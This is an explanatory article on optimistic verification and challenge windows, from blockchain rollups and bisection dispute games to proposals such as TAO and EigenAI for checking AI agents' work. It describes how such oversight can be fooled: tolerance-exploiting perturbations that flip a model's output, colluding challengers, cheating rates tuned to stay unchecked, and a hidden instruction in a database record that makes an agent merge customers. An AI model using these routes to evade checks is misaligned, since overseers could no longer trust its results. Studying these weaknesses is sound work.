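# Optimistic verification with challenge windows for overseeing AI agents

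## What is optimistic verification, and what would it mean for an AI agent's work?

Optimistic verification is a way of accepting the results of work without checking them unless someone disputes them. After a result is submitted, others have a fixed period in which to dispute it, and if nobody does, the result stands. Blockchain engineers developed the method in the late 2010s to reduce repeated computation in systems like Ethereum, a public ledger that also runs programs, where thousands of computers each repeat every computation to keep the ledger in agreement. Since 2025, several designs have applied it to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a user's goal through software tools, such as by editing files or running code.

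### The life of one result

The party that submits a result, called the proposer, first locks up a sum of money, the bond, which it will lose if the result turns out to be false. Submission opens the challenge window, which lasts several days on the large blockchain systems. Anyone who inspects the result during that time is a watcher. Usually the watchers find nothing wrong and the window closes. The result then has finality, meaning nobody can dispute it, and the proposer can reclaim its bond.

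A watcher that finds an error becomes a challenger by opening a dispute, usually with a bond of its own. An adjudicator then decides the dispute. On a blockchain, the adjudicator is a contract, which is a program that runs on the chain; elsewhere it could be a committee, a court or an AI model. Both sides have deadlines, and whoever misses one loses the dispute. The loser forfeits its bond, a penalty called slashing. According to Ethereum's documentation page *Optimistic Rollups*, the challenger receives only part of a cheating proposer's bond, and the system destroys the rest. Otherwise, two colluding parties could stage disputes and pass the same money back and forth without losing any.

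A result becomes final if nobody challenges it before the challenge window closes, whether ten watchers re-ran it and found it correct or nobody opened it.

### Rollups, and why withdrawals wait

The main users of the method are rollups, blockchains that execute transactions themselves and post the results to a base chain such as Ethereum. A rollup's operator collects a batch of transactions, calculates the new balances, and sends a contract on Ethereum the compressed transactions plus a short fingerprint of the resulting accounts. Ethereum stores the data without repeating the calculation. According to *An Incomplete Guide to Rollups* (2021), by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, a simple token transfer used about 45,000 units of "gas", Ethereum's measure of computing effort, when Ethereum ran it directly, and under 300 inside a rollup.

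When a dispute arises, the parties first narrow their disagreement to a single step of the computation, and Ethereum runs only that step. If $C$ is the work of having the base chain check a result in full, $D$ is the work of settling a dispute, and $d$ is the share of results that somebody disputes, then the base chain does an average of $dD$ work per result instead of $C$. The watchers also do work. If $w$ watchers each do $c$ work per result, the total is $dD + wc$, and the method saves work only while that total stays below $C$. On Ethereum the total is well below $C$, because $C$ includes thousands of machines repeating the same work. But an honest watcher of a rollup still re-runs every transaction, and *An Incomplete Guide to Rollups* lists this as a drawback of the optimistic design.

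Rollups make users wait to withdraw money. The contract records each new fingerprint at once, and if the result turns out to be false, it can delete that fingerprint and everything that depended on it. But it cannot recover money that has moved to an ordinary Ethereum account, so it holds each withdrawal until the window has closed, traditionally after about seven days. Users who don't want to wait can sell their pending withdrawal to a liquidity provider, a business that pays them immediately for a fee. The provider can do this safely because it re-runs the chain itself and knows the withdrawal is valid, so it doesn't need the protection that the delay gives to people who have not checked.

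### Where the method came from

The core idea is older than Ethereum. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) considered a client with a weak computer who rents computing power from a seller they do not trust. They proposed giving the same job to several servers. If the answers differ, the client can question the servers to find the correct one, as long as at least one server is honest, and the number of rounds grows only logarithmically. Their prototype, Quin, did this for ordinary Windows programs on commercial clouds. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), named such protocols refereed delegation, with the weak client as the referee.

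In that design, the client hires its checkers along with its worker, and every server computes every job. Two proposals from 2017 instead left the checking to anyone who chose to do it. In *Plasma*, Poon and Buterin (2017) described side chains that report only fingerprints of their transactions to Ethereum. An observer who spots a false fingerprint has until an agreed deadline to prove it is false, and if they do, the system penalises whoever posted it. Poon and Buterin expected people with money on a chain to watch that chain. If nobody watches, they wrote, the system presumes that the computation is correct or the result doesn't matter. The claim that the result doesn't matter is easy to doubt, since an error can hurt people who never knew there was anything to watch.

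Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, proposed Truebit, a market in which anyone could post a heavy computation and anyone could solve or check it. They were also early critics of the one-honest-watcher assumption, now the standard security claim for optimistic systems, which holds that a single honest, capable and connected watcher is enough to stop every false result. The claim is sound if such a watcher exists, but they did not expect one to, because they thought nobody would keep donating computing power to a large public system without pay. Truebit was therefore to plant deliberate errors and offer large prizes for finding them.

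Rollups grew out of a weakness in Plasma. Plasma posted only a fingerprint of its transactions to Ethereum, so an operator could withhold the transactions themselves, and watchers could not then prove that one was false. Plasma relied on each asset's owner to look after it, which fails for assets with no particular owner, such as a shared trading pool. Rollups post the transaction data itself to the base chain, so anyone can check it. The name "optimistic rollups" came from former members of the research team Plasma Group, according to an update to *Minimal Viable Merged Consensus*, a post on an Ethereum research forum.

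On 24 October 2026, rollups of all types held $30.94 billion, according to L2BEAT, a site that tracks them. Base held $14.94 billion of that, and Arbitrum One held $10.11 billion. Arbitrum typically uses a challenge window of 6.4 days. Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* explains that anyone can now open a challenge there, whereas the earlier protocol allowed only those on an approved list to do so.

Base, the largest of them, gave up the pure form of the method in 2026. Base says it did so because withdrawals took at least seven days and because someone had to dispute every bad proposal, so a false result could become final if challengers ran out of money. Proposals on Base now come with a proof, normally a signature from a sealed part of a processor that has re-run the transactions, so a result is no longer accepted only because nobody disputed it. If a second, purely mathematical proof supports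 the same result, the wait is one day. With only one proof, the wait was initially seven days, and Base later cut it to five. Outsiders can still dispute a result during the wait.

### Why accepting by default attracts people who run agents

On Ethereum, checking cost too much relative to the work, and companies that use AI agents have much the same problem with human reviewers. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Murray reports on an economic model by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu in which AI makes work cheap to produce while the capacity to judge it stays scarce. AI systems write thousands of lines of code in minutes. People try to review it line by line and fall behind, and the code often ships anyway. Passi and Singh (2026), who did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, write in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents lose much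 of their practical value if users must review every action.

A challenge window is appealing because the agent keeps its speed and people review only the work that somebody objects to. This is less strict than carefully reviewing everything, but often there is no such review to replace. A firm that ships unread code already accepts work by default, with no stated period for objections and nobody who pays when an objection is right, so a window would make its oversight stricter. Catalini expects the profits to go to companies that can underwrite the risks of what their AI produces, which he calls "liability as a service", and a bond is a small, explicit version of that.

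Passi and Singh also observe that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent and stop noticing the failures. This should concern anyone considering optimistic verification. Blockchain designers face a similar financial problem, called the verifier's dilemma, in which checking stops being profitable once results are almost always correct.

### An agent in a customer database

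A company might use an agent to correct addresses in its customer records, merge entries that seem to belong to one person and close accounts that look dormant. Each edit appears in the database immediately, but the system keeps the old version. The edit becomes final after 24 hours unless someone objects.

The proposer is the agent together with whoever runs it, such as an outside vendor. An agent has no money to lose, so the vendor posts the bond, perhaps as a deposit or a share of its monthly fee. The sales staff could act as watchers, as could the customers if the company tells them about the edits. One morning, the agent merges the records of two customers named Maria Lopez. Six hours later, an account manager who knows both women objects, becoming the challenger. The company's data manager, acting as adjudicator, reviews the evidence, separates the records and docks the vendor's deposit.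 If that account manager had been on holiday, the merge would have become final the next morning and the system would have discarded the old version.

The roles carry over fairly well, but other things do not. Anyone with the data can check whether a rollup's posted result follows from the transactions, whereas whether two records describe the same person depends on facts outside the database. The agent's edits also have effects before they are final. A customer whose account it closes by mistake loses access within a minute, and a form letter may go out the same afternoon.

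### Pre-approval, proofs and sampling

To compare the method with its alternatives, suppose the agent makes 1,000 edits a day, ten of them wrong, and a person needs two minutes to check each edit.

Under pre-approval, no edit takes effect until a reviewer has accepted it. This takes 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, of reviewing a day, and delays every edit until a reviewer gets to it. In return, every edit is at least shown to a reviewer before it takes effect. How useful that is depends on how closely the reviewer is still reading by the 800th edit.

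The proposer can instead attach a cryptographic proof to every result, a piece of data that lets anyone quickly confirm that the proposer ran the agreed program on the agreed input. Nobody has to watch for errors or wait out a challenge window, so this is the strongest guarantee available for computations that suit it. But the proposer has to do extra computing to make the proof. Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Game of Coding*, report that this can take more computing than the original task even at moderate sizes, and that a single server typically manages around 100 million gates (elementary logical operations), far below what modern workloads need. Most such schemes also need exact arithmetic, whereas machine learning uses rounded numbers. These engineering limits may well ease. Buterin predicted in 2021 that proofs would eventually win out for rollups in all uses, and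 Base has since moved some way in that direction. Even a fast proof, though, could show only that a particular model, given particular inputs, output an instruction to merge two records in the database. It could not show that both records describe the same Maria Lopez.

Random sampling takes much less time. If the company checks 5% of edits, checking takes an hour and forty minutes a day and has about a 40% chance of catching at least one of the day's ten errors. Any errors it misses stand. Over a month or two, the company gets a decent estimate of how often the agent is wrong, which it would not get from a lack of challenges or from a proof. Sampling can also deter a vendor from deliberately cutting corners if the fine is large enough. If the vendor gains $g$ from cheating and the company checks a fraction $p$ of results, the expected fine exceeds the gain only if the fine is more than $g/p$,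 which here is twenty times the gain. The threat of a fine reduces the agent's unintentional mistakes only if the vendor responds by building a better agent.

With optimistic verification, the data manager might rule on a dozen disputes a day, ten of them valid and a couple mistaken, provided the watchers find every bad edit. That figure leaves out the time watchers spend checking. If one employee reads all 1,000 edits to find the ten bad ones, the company still spends its 33 hours, and the only gain is that the edits didn't wait for review. If nobody reads them, the company spends no time on checking but has no protection. The method is worth having when $c$ is small, meaning watchers can check with far less effort than a reviewer. For example, a customer can see at a glance that the address on a confirmation email is wrong, and will report it without being paid. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues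 say the method works even when most participants are dishonest, as long as there is one honest challenger and the computation gives the same answer to everyone who runs it.

### Five conditions

That guarantee depends on five conditions, all of which must hold for the same result, because an unchallenged error looks just like a correct result that nobody had reason to challenge.

1. Someone looks. A right to object is worth nothing on an edit that no one opens.
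2. The watcher can see the error. Rollups publish the data needed to recompute every result. A log that shows a customer's new address, but not the message the agent took it from, gives a watcher nothing to compare.
3. The challenge gets through before the window closes. Teutsch and Reitwießner warned that if someone could keep challenges off the blockchain, the results might be catastrophic. The same worry keeps rollup windows long: *Stage 1 update*, a post on L2BEAT's forum, supports a minimum of five days instead of seven for rollups at an intermediate level of maturity, and only after setting aside the strongest censorship attacks. In an office the equivalent failure is duller, for instance a complaints inbox that nobody reads at weekends.
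4. The adjudicator can decide the dispute correctly. A contract can re-run one step of a computation. The data manager has to find out who Maria Lopez is.
5. The harm can wait, or someone can undo it. A rollup meets this by holding the money back. The company can restore an old address from its saved copy, but it cannot recall a letter that has already gone out to the wrong Maria Lopez.

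## How is a dispute settled without redoing all the work?

Ethereum needs to run only one step of a disputed computation. The proposer and the challenger find that step by comparing the intermediate states of their two runs to see where they disagree. The specification Base publishes has three parts: a program that recomputes the disputed result, a virtual machine (a simulated processor) that breaks the program into single instructions, and a game in which the two sides search for the instruction they disagree about.

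### Fixing the intermediate states

A computation of $n$ steps passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$, where $s_0$ contains the input and $s_n$ the result. Each state is the machine's entire memory, which is too much to post on a blockchain, so the parties post hashes instead. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes, and finding two different inputs with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.

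The proposer hashes every state, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. This structure is called a hash tree, or Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. Posting the root commits the proposer to every state, so a cheating proposer cannot change its account of the computation after seeing which part the challenger is checking. If the proposer later reveals the hash of one state, it also supplies the neighbouring hashes on the way up the tree, so anyone can recompute the root and check that it matches. For a trillion states, the proposer supplies about 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes.

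### Halving the disagreement

Suppose a computation has $2^{40}$ steps, about 1.1 trillion, and the proposer's states are wrong from step 700 billion onwards. Both sides accept the starting state and disagree about the final one. The proposer reveals its hash of the halfway state, and the challenger compares it with its own. If the hashes match, the runs still agreed at that point, so the search moves to the second half. If they differ, it moves to the first half.

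| Round | Disputed stretch | Midpoint | Do the hashes match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1,099,511,627,776 | 549,755,813,888 | Yes |
| 2 | 549,755,813,888 to 1,099,511,627,776 | 824,633,720,832 | No |
| 3 | 549,755,813,888 to 824,633,720,832 | 687,194,767,360 | Yes |
| 4 | 687,194,767,360 to 824,633,720,832 | 755,914,244,096 | No |

The disputed stretch is about a billion steps long after 10 rounds, about a million after 20, 1,024 after 30, and one step after 40. The two sides now agree on state 699,999,999,999 and disagree on the next. One of them gives the contract the few pieces of memory that the disputed instruction reads, with hashes to show that they belong to the agreed state. The contract runs the instruction and compares the outcome with the two claims.

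In general, the search takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds for a computation of $n$ steps, so a computation twice as long needs only one more round. Only the adjudicator saves work, because each side still has to run all $2^{40}$ steps, which takes about 18 minutes at a billion steps a second.

The version deployed on Optimism, another large rollup, splits the search into two stages. In its *Fault Dispute Game*, the sides first compare fingerprints of the whole chain's state to find the block of transactions they disagree about, then search over the instructions in that block. They therefore need instruction-level states for one block only. For Arbitrum's BoLD, *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that the honest side needs at most 60 transactions, each using about half a million units of gas. The total is about 30 million units, the capacity of a single Ethereum block at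 the time. Ethereum adds about 50,000 blocks during a week-long window, so the transactions fit easily unless an attacker exhausts the honest side's money or keeps its transactions out.

### Why an honest party wins

When a result is false, an honest challenger wins because two facts hold at the start of every round. Both sides accept the state at the lower end of the disputed stretch, and that state is correct because the challenger accepts only states it has computed itself. They disagree about the state at the upper end, where the proposer's version is wrong. Whatever the proposer reveals at the midpoint, both facts still hold for the half that the challenger chooses. After the last round, the sides share a correct state $s_k$, and the proposer has committed to a false $s_{k+1}$. The contract computes the true $s_{k+1}$ from $s_k$, and the proposer loses.

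However cleverly the cheater lies at each midpoint, it can only change which step exposes it. An honest proposer is safe because every state it reveals is correct, so there is no false step to find.

The strategy needs no judgement, so a program can follow it. In Base's *Honest Challenger FDG*, the challenger compares the other side's claim with its own hash at the same position. If the two match, it moves the dispute to a later point, and if not, it attacks the claim. Ceresa and Sánchez (2025), in *Towards a Mechanization of Fraud Proof Games in Lean*, wrote winning strategies for honest players on both sides and proved them correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. Their proofs cover the part of the game played with hash trees, but not the machine that runs the last step.

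Ceresa and Sánchez also point out that the proposer's result is false if a challenger wins, but may still be false if the challenger loses, because the challenger may have chosen the wrong half by mistake or on purpose to help the proposer. If a system treated one failed challenge as proof of correctness, a dishonest proposer could finalise a false result by having an accomplice challenge it and lose.

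The game's guarantee holds only if the computation is deterministic, meaning that the same state always leads to the same next state on every honest machine. Otherwise, two honest parties could reach different hashes, and one of them would lose its bond. According to *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* (2022), Arbitrum's users rely on its virtual machine being defined and implemented to be deterministic.

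Both sides must also start from the same inputs. In Base's specification, the program can get data only by requesting it by hash through a channel called a pre-image oracle, and data that doesn't match the hash fails the check. Each dispute specifies the latest Ethereum block the program can use, so neither side can win by reading newer history than the other. The data behind the hashes must be public too, which Plasma could not guarantee.

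Finally, the contract has to run the last step correctly. If its version of an instruction differs from the one the honest party ran, the honest party loses even after 40 rounds of correct moves. A bug in a few lines of a deployed fault proof's step checker can therefore undo the whole guarantee.

### Why neural networks break exact comparison

The game isn't limited to blockchain transactions. In Optimism's *The Game's Afoot*, the last step can be any function of the right form. A neural network is also a long computation made of simple steps, so the same search should settle whether someone ran an AI model correctly. The obstacle is making the model's computation deterministic.

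Neural networks calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest, so the order of addition affects the answer. In 32-bit arithmetic, $(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000$ equals 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding, whereas $(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1$ equals 1. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a sum of thousands of terms among many small processing units and combines the partial sums in an order that depends on the chip, the software library and sometimes the timing of the run.

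Rounding differences between GPUs are usually tiny, but a hash changes completely when one bit of its input changes. Two honest parties with different GPUs could therefore get different hashes near the start of the computation, and the search would lead them to a rounding difference. The contract would then take an honest party's bond. A blockchain's virtual machine also cannot step through a GPU's instructions, so the final check needs a new design too.

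### TAO: allowing for rounding

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026), presented at the EuroSys conference, allows honest results to differ within set limits. The model's owner first publishes hash-tree roots for the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and for its operator graph. An operator is one large calculation, such as a matrix multiplication, and the graph records which operators feed into which others. The models tested had between 1,000 and 5,000 operators. A proposer runs the model on any hardware and posts a hash covering the input and output, and the challenge window then opens.

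A challenger re-runs the model and opens a dispute if its answer differs from the proposer's by more than the published limits. The proposer then cuts the graph into $N$ consecutive slices and posts hashes of each slice's inputs and outputs. The challenger re-runs the slices and names the first whose output is too far off, which means it accepts everything before that slice, including the slice's inputs. The proposer cuts the named slice up again, and they repeat the process until a single operator is left. With two slices per round, this took 11 to 13 rounds on the tested models. BERT-large, an older language model, needed about three rounds with twelve or more slices per round.

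The limits come from two error models. The theoretical one follows from IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, under which each basic operation has a relative rounding error of at most $u$, or $2^{-24}$ for 32-bit numbers. If a machine adds $n$ numbers one after another and gets $\hat{s}$ instead of the exact sum $s$, then

$$|\hat{s} - s| \le \gamma_{n-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i|, \qquad \gamma_k = \frac{ku}{1-ku}.$$

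This covers the worst case, in which every rounding error pushes the same way. Yao and colleagues prefer a probabilistic version, which assumes that rounding errors are independent and average out to zero, so they partly cancel. This shrinks $\gamma_k$ to about $4u\sqrt{k}$, and the bound holds with at least 99.93% probability. For $k = 4{,}096$, the worst-case factor is about $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ and the probabilistic one is about $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$, sixteen times tighter. Both apply to one operator at a time, because bounds carried through thousands of operators would be too loose to use.

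To build the empirical model, the researchers ran 50 inputs per AI model on four types of GPU (Nvidia's RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100) and recorded how much each operator's output differed between each pair of GPUs. They set tolerances at many percentiles by taking the largest difference seen at each one and multiplying it by three for safety. A typical number in the output therefore has to match closely, while a few outliers may differ more. For the two language models they compared, the observed differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

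The limits also determine who decides the last step. If any number in the disputed output falls outside the theoretical bound, the proposer loses its bond because it cannot prove otherwise. This check doesn't depend on a vote. If the output is inside the theoretical bound but outside the empirical thresholds, a small sampled committee re-runs that one operator and decides by majority. A dishonest majority can therefore approve a false result in this range even when an honest challenger disputes it, which weakens the assumption, used by rollups, that one honest watcher is enough.

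Yao and colleagues then attacked their own system. Their attacker knows the weights, the input and all the limits. It adds small errors to the outputs of many operators at once, using a gradient-based search to find the errors that push the model towards a different answer, and succeeds if the answer changes while every operator stays within its limits. They tried this on ResNet-152, which classifies images, on BERT-large classifying text, and on Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, where the goal was to change the next token (a word or piece of a word). The success rates were:

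| Limits in force | ResNet-152 | BERT-large | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical, at every setting tested | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Theoretical, probabilistic | 0% | 0% | up to 2.4% |
| Theoretical, worst-case | 0% | up to 58.6% | up to 12.6% |

The low figure of 2.4% therefore depends on the assumption that errors are independent. With the bounds that hold unconditionally, the attacker could change BERT-large's answer more than half the time when it aimed for the easiest targets. With empirical thresholds, the attacker's success rate stayed at 0% even when the researchers loosened them threefold, and none of 1,000 honest runs set off a false dispute. But the 0% comes from 1,250 attempts with one kind of attack, so it can't rule out a true success rate of one in a thousand, or that a better attacker would succeed.

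Even a small rate matters for an agent, because its transcript may run to thousands of tokens, and someone who needs to change only one of them, say from "no" to "yes", gets many tries. Long outputs can also differ between honest parties, because when two tokens are almost equally likely, a harmless rounding difference can decide between them and change all the text that follows. Yao and colleagues propose a tie-breaking rule fixed in advance and an earlier search round to find the first disputed token, but they tested attacks only on single predictions.

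The software settings that make each GPU's behaviour as repeatable as possible slow ordinary runs only slightly, with Qwen3-8B taking 0.3% longer to answer. Across four models, including the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-5, a dispute required the challenger to do between 0.39 and 1.24 times the work of one ordinary run of the model, and the contracts used about 2 million units of gas. Before the dispute, the challenger also had to re-run the whole model to find out that something was wrong, which the 0.3% doesn't include.

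TAO also works only for models that challengers can re-run, such as those with public weights. An agent built on a closed commercial model would qualify only if the provider let approved outsiders run the same weights. When a new chip or library rounds differently from those already measured, honest proposers may face disputes until someone updates the thresholds.

### EigenAI: making every run identical

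The alternative is to remove the differences. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service from Eigen Labs. The company's EigenLayer system lets people who have locked up ether to secure Ethereum also pledge it as security for other services. Each request fixes the model, the software package, the driver version, the GPU type and the seed for random choices. Custom code adds numbers in a fixed order. The proposer's output must then match, byte for byte, the output of anyone else who runs the same request on the same type of GPU.

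The team ran 1,000 prompts on two separate H100 machines, and every hash matched across 10,000 runs. Answers took about 1.8% longer than with Nvidia's standard library. However, no outputs matched between an A100 and an H100. The hashes covered the model's raw scores as well as its text, and those scores differed by only about one part in ten million, so the wording may often have been the same. Faulty memory also caused mismatches during testing until the team required error-correcting memory. A test for identical bytes cannot distinguish a proposer's fraud from harmless numerical differences or faulty memory.

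EigenAI settles a dispute by re-running the entire request, without halving. A sampled committee, weighted by pledged money, does this inside sealed parts of its members' processors, which keep the user's data private, and each member votes on whether the bytes match. The committee therefore repeats all the work several times, but only when someone objects. This is practical because a language model takes seconds to produce one answer. It would be infeasible for a computation of $2^{40}$ steps on Ethereum.

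A single honest watcher can detect a false answer in this scheme, but it cannot get the proposer punished on its own. The proposer keeps its bond if at least two-thirds of the committee confirm its output, and loses it otherwise. Dishonest members with slightly over a third of the votes can therefore make an honest proposer lose its bond. Alves and colleagues assume that honest parties hold at least two-thirds of the pledged money, but a randomly sampled committee can easily have a smaller honest share than the pool.

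TAO and EigenAI thus require trust in different things. EigenAI gets a simple yes-or-no test by requiring everyone to use the same hardware, but it needs a committee for every dispute. TAO allows mixed hardware and can settle crude frauds, such as a swapped model, without a vote, but someone has to measure and maintain its thresholds. *Verde* (2025) aims for identical results on mixed hardware. Its library, RepOps, performs floating-point operations in the same order on different GPUs, so that exact comparison works again, but this makes them slower. The total computation, including the second server that the method needs, stays below ten times that of running the program once. That limit is far above the overhead of EigenAI (1.8%) or TAO (0.3%) in normal operation.

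EigenAI also has a gap in verifying an agent's calls to outside tools, such as a search engine or a customer database. The answers from these tools can change from one minute to the next, so a request can include a hash of the tool outputs that the prompt refers to, which ensures that a re-run uses the same text. But signed records of the calls themselves are still future work, and without them a committee cannot tell whether the tool returned that text or the proposer made it up.

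### A spot-check in milliseconds

Every design so far needs a watcher willing to re-run the model. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, a March paper from a team that includes researchers at Offchain Labs, the company behind Arbitrum, let the client check a small random part instead. In a neural network, the value of each unit, its activation, comes from the units that feed into it:

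$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij} a_i\Big),$$

where the $w_{ij}$ are weights and $\phi$ is a fixed function. The proposer runs the model and commits to all the activations with a hash tree. The client then picks a random output unit, and the proposer reveals its activation together with the activations and weights that feed into it. The client recalculates the unit, moves to a random one of its inputs, and repeats this until it reaches the original input.

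When the team compared different models on the same input, the early layers were nearly identical and the differences appeared mostly in later ones. Checking one random unit would often miss fraud, so the check follows a path that crosses every layer and ends at the input, which the proposer cannot alter.

On Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, committing to the activations took 5.8 milliseconds. A full cryptographic proof with zkLLM took 388 seconds on the same machine. The client's check took about 12 milliseconds. The evidence was 3.4 megabytes, larger than the 183-kilobyte full proof.

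The client gets a weaker guarantee in exchange for speed. The method works best against a proposer that secretly runs a different, perhaps cheaper, model and submits that model's activations. Anchuri and colleagues could tell Llama-2-7B's chat version from its base version on every path they tested, although the two have very similar weights. They also tried to forge activations to fit a false output, and every attempt on Llama failed across millions of paths. But the tolerance matters here too. On a toy three-layer network, one forging method never succeeded when the check allowed an error of 0.0001, but succeeded for 73% of samples when it allowed 0.1.

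A more careful cheat could change a single unit in a layer of $N$ units, which one random path would find with a probability of only $1/N$. Llama-2-7B has layers at least 4,096 units wide. A fine must exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection, so here it would have to be more than 4,096 times what the cheat earns. Even a 50% chance of catching the change would require checking about 2,800 paths. The team acknowledges that it is an open problem whether the method can stop arbitrary cheating on a large language model. For now it is a good way to catch a provider that routinely substitutes a cheaper model, because the substitution can be detected over many requests, but it would be a poor defence against someone who wants to falsify one important answer.

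The same paper has a version of the halving game for neural networks, in which two servers disagree and at least one is honest. The servers put the network's units in order and search for the first activation on which they differ. Because a unit may depend on many earlier ones, each entry also includes a hash of everything before it, so agreement at one point implies agreement at all earlier points. The referee recalculates one unit at the end. The comparison is exact, so rounding differences would again be a problem for two honest servers with different GPUs.

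### Running the model faithfully and doing the job well

Like cryptographic proofs, these methods show only that a stated model produced the stated output from a stated input. This protects a customer who pays for a large model from getting a small one, and it stops a proposer from editing an agent's answer afterward. Alves and colleagues define the correctness they aim for in this sense, as a match with what the declared model produces for the declared request. One of their suggested uses is an AI judge that settles bets on a prediction market. A successful re-run would show that the model ruled that the event happened, but the ruling could still be wrong.

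Suppose the vendor in the Maria Lopez case used EigenAI and the account manager challenged the merge there. The committee would run the same model on the same two records with the same seed and get the same instruction to merge them, byte for byte. It would vote unanimously for the vendor, which would keep its bond, and the merge would become final. The same would happen if one of the records had contained a hidden instruction from a fraudster telling the agent to merge them, because that text is part of the agreed input and the model would follow it on every re-run. To win, the account manager needs an adjudicator that can judge the quality of the work.

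## Why would anyone check work that is almost always right?

A dispute begins only after a watcher finds an error, which requires checking work that is nearly always correct. A watcher of a well-run rollup pays for computers every day but may never earn anything, because its only reward is a share of the bond of a proposer it catches. If it stops checking for a month, probably nothing will go wrong. The verifier's dilemma is that the other watchers can reason the same way, and once they have all stopped, a false result can become final.

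### From miners to rollup watchers

Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named this problem the verifier's dilemma. They studied miners, who compete to add blocks of transactions to a blockchain such as Bitcoin and are supposed to check each new block before building on it. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues, 2020) points out that Ethereum did not reward miners for checking. Miners that spent computing power on it also had less left for the race to add the next block. Luu and colleagues concluded that rational miners have good reason to accept blockchains they have not validated. This incentive did little harm when blocks took almost no work to check, but it grew with the amount of computation in each block.

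*How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) suggested letting miners challenge bad blocks, with rewards for finding errors and penalties for false alarms. Optimistic rollups work this way. Their watchers have a reason to check, which miners lacked, but they get paid only if there is an error to find. *Optimistic Rollup is not secure enough than you think*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that the incentive to check a rollup weakens as the rollup gets safer. The post also quotes Buterin's view that small rollups can rely on altruism, while larger ones need more explicit reasoning about who will check them.

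### One proposer and one watcher

Suppose a proposer gains $G$ if a false result becomes final and loses its bond $B$ if the watcher catches it. The watcher pays $c$ to check a result and earns a reward $R$ if the result turns out to be false. Leaving out the ordinary fee for honest work, the payoffs are as follows, with the proposer's first:

| | Watcher checks | Watcher does not check |
|---|---|---|
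| False result | $-B,\; R-c$ | $G,\; 0$ |
| Correct result | $0,\; -c$ | $0,\; 0$ |

If the watcher always checked, the proposer would never cheat. The watcher would then be spending $c$ on checks that found nothing, so it would stop, and the proposer would start cheating. Li concludes from this cycle in *On the Incentive Compatibility of Optimistic Blockchain Mechanisms* that purely self-interested parties cannot sustain the intended outcome, in which nobody attacks. The game does have a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. In that equilibrium, the proposer chooses at random whether to cheat, and the watcher chooses at random whether to check.

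Let $q$ be the probability that the proposer cheats and $p$ the probability that the watcher checks. The watcher will randomise only if both of its options pay the same. Checking earns $qR - c$ on average and not checking earns nothing, so

$$q = \frac{c}{R}.$$

The proposer must also be indifferent. Cheating earns $(1-p)G - pB$ on average and honesty earns nothing, so

$$p = \frac{G}{G+B}.$$

With $c$ = \$1, $R$ = \$100, $G$ = \$1,000 and $B$ = \$200, the proposer cheats on 1% of results and the watcher checks 83% of them. About 0.17% of results, or one in 600, are false and go unchecked.

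The same figures can describe averages across many proposers and watchers. When cheating falls below 1%, checking loses money, so some watchers stop checking and cheating becomes profitable again. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) models the same kind of contest between inspectors and citizens who may commit crimes. In very large populations, the model's rates of crime and inspection circle the equilibrium without settling, so lax periods follow strict ones.

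In Li's version of the game, the attacker keeps its gain even when caught and pays a separate penalty, $T$, so the watcher checks with probability $G/T$. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024), a design for running AI models with rollup-style disputes, includes the loss $L$ that a watcher suffers when a false result gets through. The proposer then cheats with probability $c/(R+L)$, which is lower because the watcher also checks to avoid that loss.

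Conway and colleagues also note that if the proposer cheats slightly less often than this, a rational watcher never checks at all. In the example above, a proposer that cheated 0.9% of the time would earn an average of \$9 per result from cheating at no risk, whereas in equilibrium its cheating earns nothing on average. This works only if the watcher knows the cheating rate and responds to nothing else, but a patient proposer could establish that rate through its track record.

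The equilibrium rate of unchecked false claims can be extremely low. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) gives the example of a rollup that holds \$1 billion. A check costs \$1, the proposer's \$1 million bond goes to whoever catches a false claim, and the watcher loses a \$100,000 deposit if it misses one. In equilibrium, the watcher checks 99.9% of claims, and about one claim in 1.1 billion is false and unchecked. At one claim an hour, that would be about one theft every 125,000 years. As Li says, the probability is never zero, but it hardly matters for a rollup with these numbers, provided the watcher behaves as the model predicts.

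The figure is so low because the watcher spends \$1 for a chance at \$1 million. Checking an agent's work seldom offers such a large reward relative to its cost. If an expert charges \$100 to check a report and the reward for finding it wrong is \$1,000, checking loses money on average once fewer than 10% of reports are wrong.

### What a larger bond changes

Economists call this contest the inspection game. Its well-known paradox is that a harsher penalty does not reduce crime in equilibrium, because the crime rate depends only on the inspector's cost and reward. Instead, the harsher penalty lets inspectors inspect less often. Ishikawa and Fontanari credit the game to Tsebelis, who used it to show that treating the chance of getting caught as fixed is a mistake, because it depends on what both sides do.

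Optimistic systems partly escape the paradox because the watcher's reward comes out of the bond, so a larger bond can also mean a larger reward. With $c$ = \$1 and $G$ = \$1,000 throughout, the results are:

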